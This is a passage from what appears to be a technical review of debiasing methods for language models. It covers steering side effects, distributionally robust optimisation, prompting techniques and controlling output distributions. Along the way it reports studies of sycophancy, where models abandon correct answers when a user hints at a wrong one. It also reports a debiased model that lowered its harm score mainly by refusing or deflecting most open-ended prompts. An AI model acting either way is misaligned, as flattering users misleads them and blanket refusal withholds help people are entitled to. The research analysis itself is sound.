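The results for profession suggest that this kind of general damage was common. The iCAT for profession fell by an average of 3.16 points when the methods targeted profession and 3.20 when they targeted race. Since the two drops are nearly equal, the loss probably has little to do with trading one bias for the other.

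Chand and colleagues report that 31.5% of off-target scores worsened, but not how many improved, although they show examples of large improvements as well as large losses. Both figures are needed to judge whether the method is systematically harmful. If it improved 30% of off-target scores, for example, it would be unpredictable but not systematically harmful.

The largest improvements and losses were both in religion, followed by gender. The paper gives two possible explanations, that models represent religion together with other social categories and that StereoSet has few items on religion and gender. The test included 78 items on religion, 242 on gender, 827 on profession and 976 on race, so chance alone would produce the largest swings in religion and the next largest in gender, as observed.

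The most direct evidence for a trade would be runs in which SS improved on the target and worsened elsewhere. The paper plots the two changes against each other and describes a dense cluster of such runs in the bottom right. But it also says that both scores improved in the bottom left. Moving right from there changes only the on-target score, so the bottom right should contain runs that failed on target and helped elsewhere. Publishing the changes for each run would show which description is correct. If there is a trade, off-target SS should worsen more in runs that succeeded on target than in runs that failed.

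### Whether biases share a representation

Chand and colleagues explain their results by entanglement, meaning that a model represents gender, race and religion in overlapping ways, so that changing one disturbs the others. For steering methods, we can work out what overlap would do. Let h be the model's activation, and let v_A and v_B be directions of length 1 that represent biases A and B. Removing A gives

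h′ = h − (h · v_A) v_A

and the component along B changes by

−(h · v_A) × (v_A · v_B)

If the directions are perpendicular, removing A leaves the component along B unchanged. If the activation leans towards A, removing A lowers the component along B when the directions point partly the same way, and raises it only when they point partly in opposite ways. Overlap is therefore as consistent with a helpful side effect as with a harmful one.

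Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured such directions in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*. They studied seven biases in which an irrelevant cue changes a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. In one, the user says "I think the answer is C"; in another, the worked examples in the prompt have wrong answers. They computed each bias's direction as the difference between the model's average activations when it followed the cue and when it did not.

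They then subtracted each direction while the model answered questions where it had given in. The table shows how often the model returned to the correct answer.

| Direction subtracted | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The bias's own | 29.2% | 18.5% |
| Another bias's | 21.9% | 13.3% |
| Random | 0.8% | 4.4% |

Removing one bias's direction also reduced the other biases, but removing a bias's own direction worked best. These results fit neither a single shared representation nor fully separate ones. The directions for four of the biases had an average cosine similarity of 0.63 in Qwen but only 0.07 in Llama (1 means the same direction, 0 perpendicular). In both models, though, removing another bias's direction was about three quarters as effective as removing the bias's own, so the overlap between directions was a poor predictor of side effects.

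This is only indirect evidence about social stereotypes, which may behave differently from cues in a prompt. The comparison also used the steering strength that recovered the most answers, regardless of how many correct answers became wrong. When Gupta and colleagues required the model to keep at least 90% of its correct answers, steering along a bias's own direction recovered 7.4% of the errors in Llama and 20.1% in Qwen.

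Another steering experiment shows why the random directions are an essential control. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) steered two models of about 70 billion parameters away from four families of cognitive bias. On a scale from 0 to 1, the learned directions reduced the bias score by an average of 0.120, and random directions reduced it by 0.113. The difference was not significant in any of the eight comparisons. Directions learned for one family also worked almost as well on the others.

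Huang and colleagues acknowledge that we would see this if any disturbance of the activations lowered the score. They also write that the learned directions consistently did better, but random directions did better in three of the eight comparisons. If disturbance alone can change a bias score, a side effect of steering is not evidence that two biases share a representation. Chand and colleagues report no control with random directions, so we cannot tell from their results whether the side effects come from entanglement or from general disturbance.

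### Biases that arise in post-training

To show that training created a bias, a researcher has to show that the earlier model didn't already have it in a hidden form. Gupta and colleagues tried to do this by comparing aligned models with their base models. On the same prompts, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B gave in to a cue 11 times and the aligned version about 5,950 times. In four of the five model families, the base model gave in less than 5% as often as the aligned one.

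A base model could still represent the cue without acting on it. To check, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from the base model's activations which questions the cue would make the aligned model get wrong. Because some questions are harder than others, they ran the same test on prompts without the cue. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the cue improved the prediction by only 0.01 to 0.09 in the four families. In the aligned models, the learned direction beat a random one by 0.20 to 0.31.

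This is good evidence that post-training created most of the susceptibility in those families, except in Qwen, whose base model was more susceptible than the aligned one. OLMo 2's developers published its intermediate versions, which show that the share of known answers the model abandoned rose from 5.3% to 57.7% after instruction fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training. That stage wasn't meant to debias the model, so the example shows how to identify a created bias but doesn't show that debiasing creates one.

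Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, report a case closer to debiasing. They compared the base and aligned versions of Llama 3 70B on stereotypes of Black people as bad, guilty or armed. In the explicit prompts, they asked the model how much it agreed that "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". In the implicit prompts, they asked it to match the words itself.

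| Prompt | Base model | Aligned model | Unbiased score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Implicit | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

Alignment nearly eliminated explicit bias but greatly increased implicit bias. Sun and colleagues suggest that the aligned model reads "black" and "white" as colors when the prompt is ambiguous, so its training against racial bias has no effect. When they replaced the words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the implicit bias score fell to 38.5%. When the prompt specified colors, the score was 93.6%, about the same as with the ambiguous prompt.

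They tested the explanation on the aligned 8-billion-parameter version. When they replaced the model's activations for "black" and "white" with activations from the phrase "Race: black and white", the implicit score fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Fine-tuning on 431 examples that treat the words as racial terms lowered the score to 42.4%. The first result is the stronger evidence, because many of the fine-tuning examples, such as one about unequal treatment by employers, probably also taught the model about discrimination.

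The experiments support the claim that recognising race makes the model suppress these pairings. It is less clear that the original 91.4% measures racial bias, because the model gave nearly the same answers when the prompt was about colors. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly read it as racial. That standard is reasonable for judging the output, but it doesn't show that the model's racial associations became stronger.

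The increase from 64.1% is also hard to interpret. Base models are worse at following instructions, and random answers would pull their implicit score towards 50%. Random answers may also explain the base model's explicit score of 49.6%. If so, alignment uncovered an association that the base model expressed less reliably. Comparing the probabilities that the base and aligned versions give to each pairing would be a better test than comparing their answers. The two models also don't match, because the 8-billion-parameter version had an explicit bias of 61.1% rather than the low explicit bias that the mechanism is meant to explain.

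The same problem could affect rebalancing. A model trained on text that never mentions a group might become worse at recognising when a question is about that group. Sun and colleagues did not test this, but a test based on their method could include some items that name the group and others that only hint at it.

### Instructions that help with some biases and not others

Huang and colleagues also tested how GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B respond to debiasing instructions, such as being told to decide only on the objective facts. The instructions made the models' choices much less dependent on the order of the options, with a gain of 40.5 points on a 100-point scale. Accuracy on questions about social stereotypes rose by 5.9 points, but accuracy on judgement tasks fell by 4.4 points.

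The judgement tasks covered 30 biases, with very different results:

| Bias | Accuracy without the instruction | Accuracy with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of control (overestimating one's influence on events) | 16.5% | 24.2% |
| Framing effect (judging the same facts differently when they are worded differently) | 17.7% | 24.3% |
| Disposition effect (selling investments that have gained and keeping those that have lost) | 82.4% | 62.8% |
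| Hyperbolic discounting (preferring a small reward now to a larger one later) | 42.8% | 21.8% |

The 21-point drop in hyperbolic discounting is unlikely to be due to chance. With 100 pairs of prompts for each bias, the drop is over three standard errors, even if we ignore that three models answered each pair.

However, "accuracy" here means how often a model's answer to a prompt with a trigger for the bias matches its answer to a control prompt without the trigger. The control prompts that the paper shows do not contain the debiasing instruction. Suppose a model estimates a 60% chance of success with or without the trigger, and the instruction makes it more cautious, so it answers 50%. Its accuracy falls because its answer no longer matches the control, even though the trigger has no effect on the model's answer.

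Such an error would reappear with every new set of items, so repeating the experiment would not reveal it. The control prompt and the trigger prompt both have to include the instruction. Until someone runs that comparison, the fall from 42.8% to 21.8% shows that the instruction changed the answers, but not that it increased hyperbolic discounting.

### Bias that is hidden but not removed

A debiased model can also score well on bias tests while keeping most of its bias. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found this in word embeddings. Earlier methods had tried to make words such as "nurse" equally close to "he" and "she". But "nurse" could still be close to "receptionist" and other words with the same stereotype, so the old association could still be detected from its neighbours.

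A summary of their paper, also titled *lipstick on a pig*, gives the main figures. They sorted gender-biased words into two clusters by similarity. Before debiasing, the clusters matched the words' original gender bias 99.9% of the time. After debiasing, they still matched 92.5% of the time with one method and 85.2% with another, compared with about 50% by chance. A classifier trained to predict a word's gender from its embedding was right 98% of the time before debiasing and 88% or 96% afterwards, depending on the method.

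The figure was 99.9% before debiasing and 92.5% after, so debiasing did not introduce this kind of bias. Any test that finds a bias in a debiased model should therefore also be run on the original. The logit steering and activation patching used by Chand and colleagues remove a single direction, much as the early methods for embeddings did, and could leave similar traces of bias.

Rebalancing might also leave traces of the original gender associations. Evening out "he" and "she" near "engineer" doesn't change how often "engineer" occurs with "beard" or "football". A researcher can check for such traces by training a classifier to predict, from the model's representation of an occupation, whether the original corpus linked that occupation to men or to women. The classifier must be tested on occupations it wasn't trained on. If it does nearly as well on the rebalanced model as on the original,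 the information is still there. Finding out whether the model uses that information requires changing a cue such as "beard" in otherwise identical sentences and measuring the effect on the model's predictions.

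## Methods that try to limit side effects

Rebalancing evens out one statistic, but the training loss doesn't penalise increases in other biases. Some newer methods have a broader aim, such as minimising the loss on the worst-off group, teaching the model a general procedure for handling stereotypes, or controlling how often its outputs mention each group.

### Minimising the worst group's loss

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a model can do badly on a small group at little cost. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) instead minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest:

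min over θ of [ max over g of L_g(θ) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and L_g for the average loss on group g. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, give each group a weight q_g and update it throughout training:

q_g ← q_g × exp(η × L_g), rescaled so that the weights sum to 1

The model then trains on each group in proportion to its weight. In this invented example, the step size η is 1.

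| Group | Starting weight | Loss at step 1 | Weight after step 1 | Loss at step 2 | Weight after step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.3% | 0.6 | 20.2% | 0.8 | 14.6% |
| B | 33.3% | 0.8 | 24.7% | 0.9 | 19.8% |
| C | 33.3% | 1.6 | 55.0% | 1.3 | 65.6% |

Step sizes used in practice are much smaller. *Not Safe for All* (2026), a study of dialects, uses 0.01, which would raise group C's weight to only 33.5% in the first step.

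The average loss is 1.0 at both steps, but group C improves while A and B get worse. DRO therefore doesn't rule out side effects, since it allows any group to get worse as long as another group is still worse off.

Sagawa and colleagues tested distributionally robust optimization (DRO) on the link between negation and contradiction in MNLI. They divided the data into six groups by label and by whether an example contained a negation word. Only 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples were entailments with a negation word. BERT's accuracy on its worst group was 66.4% after ordinary training, 64.8% with fixed weights that made all groups count equally, and 77.7% with DRO. Compared with ordinary training, DRO lowered average accuracy from 82.8% to 81.4%.

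The gain depended on stopping training early. When BERT trained until it fitted nearly every example, DRO reached only 66.4% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 65.7% for ordinary training. Once the training loss is close to zero for every group, DRO has almost nothing left to improve, which is also why the effect of fixed example weights can fade.

DRO also requires a group label for each example, so it can only protect labelled groups. Alavi notes that it's impossible to tell from a training set alone which features are shortcuts, because two different causal explanations can fit the same data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that even with labels, focusing on the group with the highest loss can produce a classifier about as biased as one from ordinary training.

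### RobustDebias

In *Robust Debias*, Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026) applied DRO to social stereotypes in BERT and three related models. They fine-tuned the models on template sentences such as "What do you think of middle-aged dads?", with the word for the group hidden. Their method, RobustDebias, uses a small additional network to sort the sentences into six clusters, giving extra weight to demographics that are rare in the data. The model then trains on the sentences with the highest losses in each cluster.

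The table shows CrowS-Pairs scores, where 50 is neutral. Each cell gives the score for ordinary fine-tuning, then the score for RobustDebias on the same text. The training text covered either only gender, race and religion, or those three plus body type, age and ability.

| Model | Demographics in the text | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 3 | 57.65 → 52.25 | 62.39 → 56.67 | 64.95 → 50.89 |
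| BERT | 6 | 62.56 → 55.56 | 68.16 → 59.73 | 66.67 → 62.86 |
| RoBERTa | 3 | 60.32 → 53.12 | 65.78 → 54.33 | 59.98 → 52.11 |
| RoBERTa | 6 | 62.57 → 54.45 | 68.89 → 54.76 | 66.78 → 52.09 |

RobustDebias scored closer to the unbiased value of 50 than ordinary fine-tuning in all 36 comparisons, which covered four models, three training sets and three biases. For three demographics, BERT's stereotype score (SS) on StereoSet was 52.25 with RobustDebias and 59.15 with ordinary fine-tuning. Its language modelling score (LMS) was also better, at 85.35 compared with 83.78.

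These results show that one method can reduce several biases at once, but they don't show how it affects untargeted groups, because gender, race and religion were all in the training text. CrowS-Pairs also covers categories such as sexual orientation and nationality, so Gandhi and colleagues could have checked biases that were absent from some of their training sets. They also didn't report scores for the original models, so it's unclear whether some of the improvement came from avoiding bias that ordinary fine-tuning added.

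It's also unclear how much of the improvement comes from protecting the worst-off group. The demographics here are topics such as gender and religion, so a model could have equal losses on sentences about each topic and still treat women and men differently. Plain group DRO, which used these topics as its groups, left BERT's SS at 59.75, slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. A version that clustered the sentences without demographic information reached 53.32, close to RobustDebias's 52.25.

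The numbers need checking. The main text describes one fine-tuning run per method, while the appendix describes an average over five seeds. In another experiment, Gandhi and colleagues split the fine-tuning into two phases. For BERT on one of the training sets, all seven methods then had the same LMS as before to two decimals, although most of their SS values changed. Separately trained models would almost never agree this closely.

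*STaR-DRO* (2026) provides some evidence, from a larger model, that DRO need not move errors from one group to another. Its variant of the method lowered the validation loss of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in all nine groups, compared with ordinary fine-tuning. But the task was to extract structured information from text, and the groups were categories of that information, so the result doesn't concern stereotypes.

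### Teaching a general procedure

Raj and colleagues' method, DebiasItYourself, adapts five techniques that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people. Each has three steps. In one, the model is given the claim that women are too emotional to lead, and it identifies the stereotype, explains why it is unfair, and replaces it with a statement about skills and experience. Other techniques have the model imagine a counterexample or take the perspective of the person being stereotyped.

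The model can learn these steps by fine-tuning on about 500 worked examples, or it can receive them in a prompt that asks it to revise its first answer. To test whether the effect carries over to other biases, Raj and colleagues used only training examples about gender and measured other biases in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. All five techniques reduced average bias in the categories left out of training, by up to 14.8% (the paper also gives this figure as 14.8 percentage points).

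This is encouraging, but religion and age are not really untargeted, because the revision prompt asks the model to look for stereotypes about any group, and most of the benefit comes from that prompt. The table shows how many points closer to neutral each model moved when the examples covered all the categories. A negative number means the model moved farther away.

| Model | CrowS-Pairs: fine-tuning only | CrowS-Pairs: revision only | StereoSet: fine-tuning only | StereoSet: revision only |
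|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7 | 11.8 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.1 | 15.0 | −0.1 | 5.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.6 | 15.4 | −0.7 | 6.6 |

In the 70-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning alone made all six bias measures slightly worse, though only the StereoSet change was clearly distinguishable from zero. Rebalancing training data also changes what a model learns, so the fine-tuning results are the closer comparison. They offer little support for the idea that training on one bias reduces others.

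Revision also overcorrected the smaller Llama model, whose StereoSet score fell from 58.3 to 45.1, shifting it from favouring stereotypes to favouring anti-stereotypes. Prompting a model to remove bias may only make stereotypical sentences less likely.

The appendix shows a clearer side effect. The smaller Llama model continued sentences such as "The woman was regarded as", and a classifier labelled the continuations. The table shows the percentage that described the person negatively.

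| Person in the prompt | Original model | With revision |
|---|---|---|
| Black person | 34.2 | 8.0 |
| White person | 11.8 | 12.8 |
| Gay person | 34.2 | 16.2 |
| Straight person | 36.0 | 18.4 |
| Man | 6.0 | 13.0 |
| Woman | 3.4 | 10.2 |

Negative descriptions became much rarer for Black and gay people but more common for men and women. In prompts about occupations, their rate rose for all six groups, from under 1% to between 6% and 9%. These changes do not show in the overall rate, which was 10.7% before and 10.3% after. Each row comes from 500 continuations of only five prompts, so the rates for single groups are uncertain.

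Refusals can also lower a bias score. On a test with 50 open-ended prompts, fine-tuning plus revision cut the harm score from 0.96 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 6. But the score for refusing or deflecting rose from 0.10 to 1.94 out of 2, which means the model was hardly answering any more.

Raj and colleagues tested reasoning with Balanced COPA and two sets of school science questions. Accuracy mostly stayed at or above the original model's level, while some rival methods that reduced bias as much lost far more accuracy. The main exception was a prompt with a worked example, which lowered Balanced COPA scores in two of the three models. Fine-tuning alone barely changed the models' biases, so its good reasoning results are unsurprising. A model can also solve many Balanced COPA items by choosing the answer closest in topic, so stable accuracy doesn't rule out a stronger semantic bias.

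### Controlling the distribution of outputs

If the aim is for half of a model's fictional engineers to be women, one can train for that directly. Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, have the model produce a hidden marker before each answer, such as "0" for a man and "1" for a woman. The marker is meant to determine the gender of the person in the answer. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

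L = L_KL + L_KTO

The first term uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the markers' probabilities P are from the target P*:

L_KL = Σ P*(a) × log [ P*(a) / P(a) ]

With a target of 50/50, this loss is 0.51 if the model gives the two markers probabilities of 90% and 10%, 0.02 if it gives them 60% and 40%, and zero if it gives them equal probabilities.

The second term is meant to make the answer match its marker. It comes from Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a form of preference optimisation that labels each answer as wanted or unwanted. Let r be the logarithm of how much likelier an answer has become since training began, and z the average of r over the model's own answers. The loss is

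1 − σ(β(r − z)) for a wanted answer

1 − σ(β(z − r)) for an unwanted one

where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β (here 0.1) sets how strongly the loss responds. Training therefore makes wanted answers likelier and unwanted ones less likely.

Jiang and colleagues asked models of 1 to 8 billion parameters for the gender of workers in various occupations, 100 times per occupation. The table shows how far the share of women was from 50%, in percentage points, averaged over 25 UK occupations. The last two columns are for stories about a day in the worker's life.

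| Training | Qwen 7B, direct question | Llama 8B, direct question | Qwen 7B, story | Llama 8B, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8 | 34.2 | 34 | 36 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on balanced answers | 8.0 | 5.2 | 34 | 36 |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | 50.0 | 50.0 | 31 | 35 |
| KL and KTO | 4.6 | 7.6 | 34 | 36 |

With the balanced training data, ordinary fine-tuning came close to an even split on direct questions, as expected from the loss in the nurse example. DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, had an error of 50 points in all four models. Jiang and colleagues conclude that these models always named the same gender, because DPO pushes a model towards a single best answer. But half of the pairs preferred a man and half a woman, so their effects should roughly cancel out. The error would also be 50 points if the answers named no gender, so the outputs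 need checking.

Ordinary fine-tuning can miss its target too. Women make up 21% of software developers in the US, and the training answers had the same proportion. After fine-tuning, women made up 2% of the developers in the outputs. Sampling can widen such gaps. If a model gives "he" a probability of 60% and the software always picks the most likely word, it will refer to every developer as "he".

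The story results matter most for anyone planning to balance a corpus. No method brought the stories close to an even gender split, although Jiang and colleagues built balanced training data for them as well. An error of 36 points means that about 86% of the people in stories about a typical occupation were of one gender. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model's earlier associations are harder to override in longer texts. Counting how often the gender of the person in a story matches the marker would test this. If the markers are balanced but the stories are not, the model is not reliably following the markers.

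The new method beat ordinary fine-tuning in only four of eight comparisons on direct questions with a 50% target. Its better overall average comes mostly from results with real-world gender ratios and from the tests on race and sentiment.

Jiang and colleagues trained for gender, race and sentiment separately and didn't report whether balancing one changed the others. They did test general abilities. Qwen 7B's score on grade-school maths fell only from 81.4% to 81.1%. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, was also stable, but at about 27% it was already close to the 25% expected from guessing, so it could hardly have dropped. Controlling the share of women also doesn't control what the model writes about them. For example, half of the engineers it describes could be women, but all of those women could be in junior roles.

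### Accepting, revising or dropping an intervention

None of these methods guarantees that other biases stay the same, so someone has to decide whether the result is good enough. Suppose a company balances "he" and "she" near occupations in the text it uses to fine-tune a model for drafting job advertisements. It trains comparison models on the original text with the same seeds and runs paired tests. The results below are invented and show points away from neutral, so lower is better.

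| Measure | Original text | Rebalanced text | Change (95% interval) | Requirement set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target: stereotypes about gender and occupation | 12 | 4 | −8 (−10 to −6) | fall by at least 5 |
| Stereotypes about Muslims | 7 | 7.5 | +0.5 (−0.5 to +1.5) | rise by at most 2 |
| Stereotypes about older people | 5 | 9 | +4 (+2.5 to +5.5) | rise by at most 2 |
| Word pair: "he" or "she" after "senior engineer" | 15 | 21 | +6 (+4 to +8) | rise by at most 3 |
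| Reasoning: content effect on matched pairs | 15 | 16 | +1 (−2 to +4) | rise by at most 3 |

The target bias clearly fell by enough, and the whole interval for Muslims is within its limit. The reasoning result is inconclusive because a rise of 4 points is still possible, so the company needs more test pairs. Stereotypes about older people and the link between "senior engineer" and men both got worse by more than the limit, even at the low end of their intervals, so the company should not accept this version.

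The company shouldn't drop the intervention yet either, because the benefit is large and the harms may be fixable. The added sentences about women may mostly describe junior engineers, in which case the company can add some about women who are senior engineers. It can also check whether the new text mentions older people less often or in different contexts, and whether the original model had the same bias in a hidden form. It should then test the revised model on new test items, because repeated changes could fit the old ones by chance. If the target bias had fallen by only 2 points, dropping the intervention would be the better choice.

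Suppose that revision fixes everything except the 4-point rise for older people. The decision now depends on values, because reasonable rules disagree:

| Rule | Original text | Rebalanced text | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average over the three stereotype scores | 8.0 | 6.8 | accept |
| Lowest score for the worst-off group | 12 | 9 | accept |
| No group may get worse by more than 2 points | – | older people: +4 | drop |

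The second rule is the principle behind DRO. *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO* (2026) uses a similar rule to choose among existing system prompts, protecting the weakest result while preserving average quality. A company could choose between two trained models in the same way.

The company has to decide whether a gain for women can justify a loss for older people, and whether a point on one test matters as much as a point on another. It also has to decide which groups to test and whether to treat an inconclusive result as safe. Statistics can be used to estimate how large and how certain a change is, but not to make these decisions. The people affected should have a say, preferably before anyone sees the results.

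Whether a side effect is acceptable also depends on how the model will be used. Job advertisements affect who applies, so if the model writes them, a rise in stereotypes about older workers is a strong reason to drop the intervention. If the model only writes fiction, the company might reasonably accept the same rise, provided that it publishes the increase along with the reduction in the bias it targeted.
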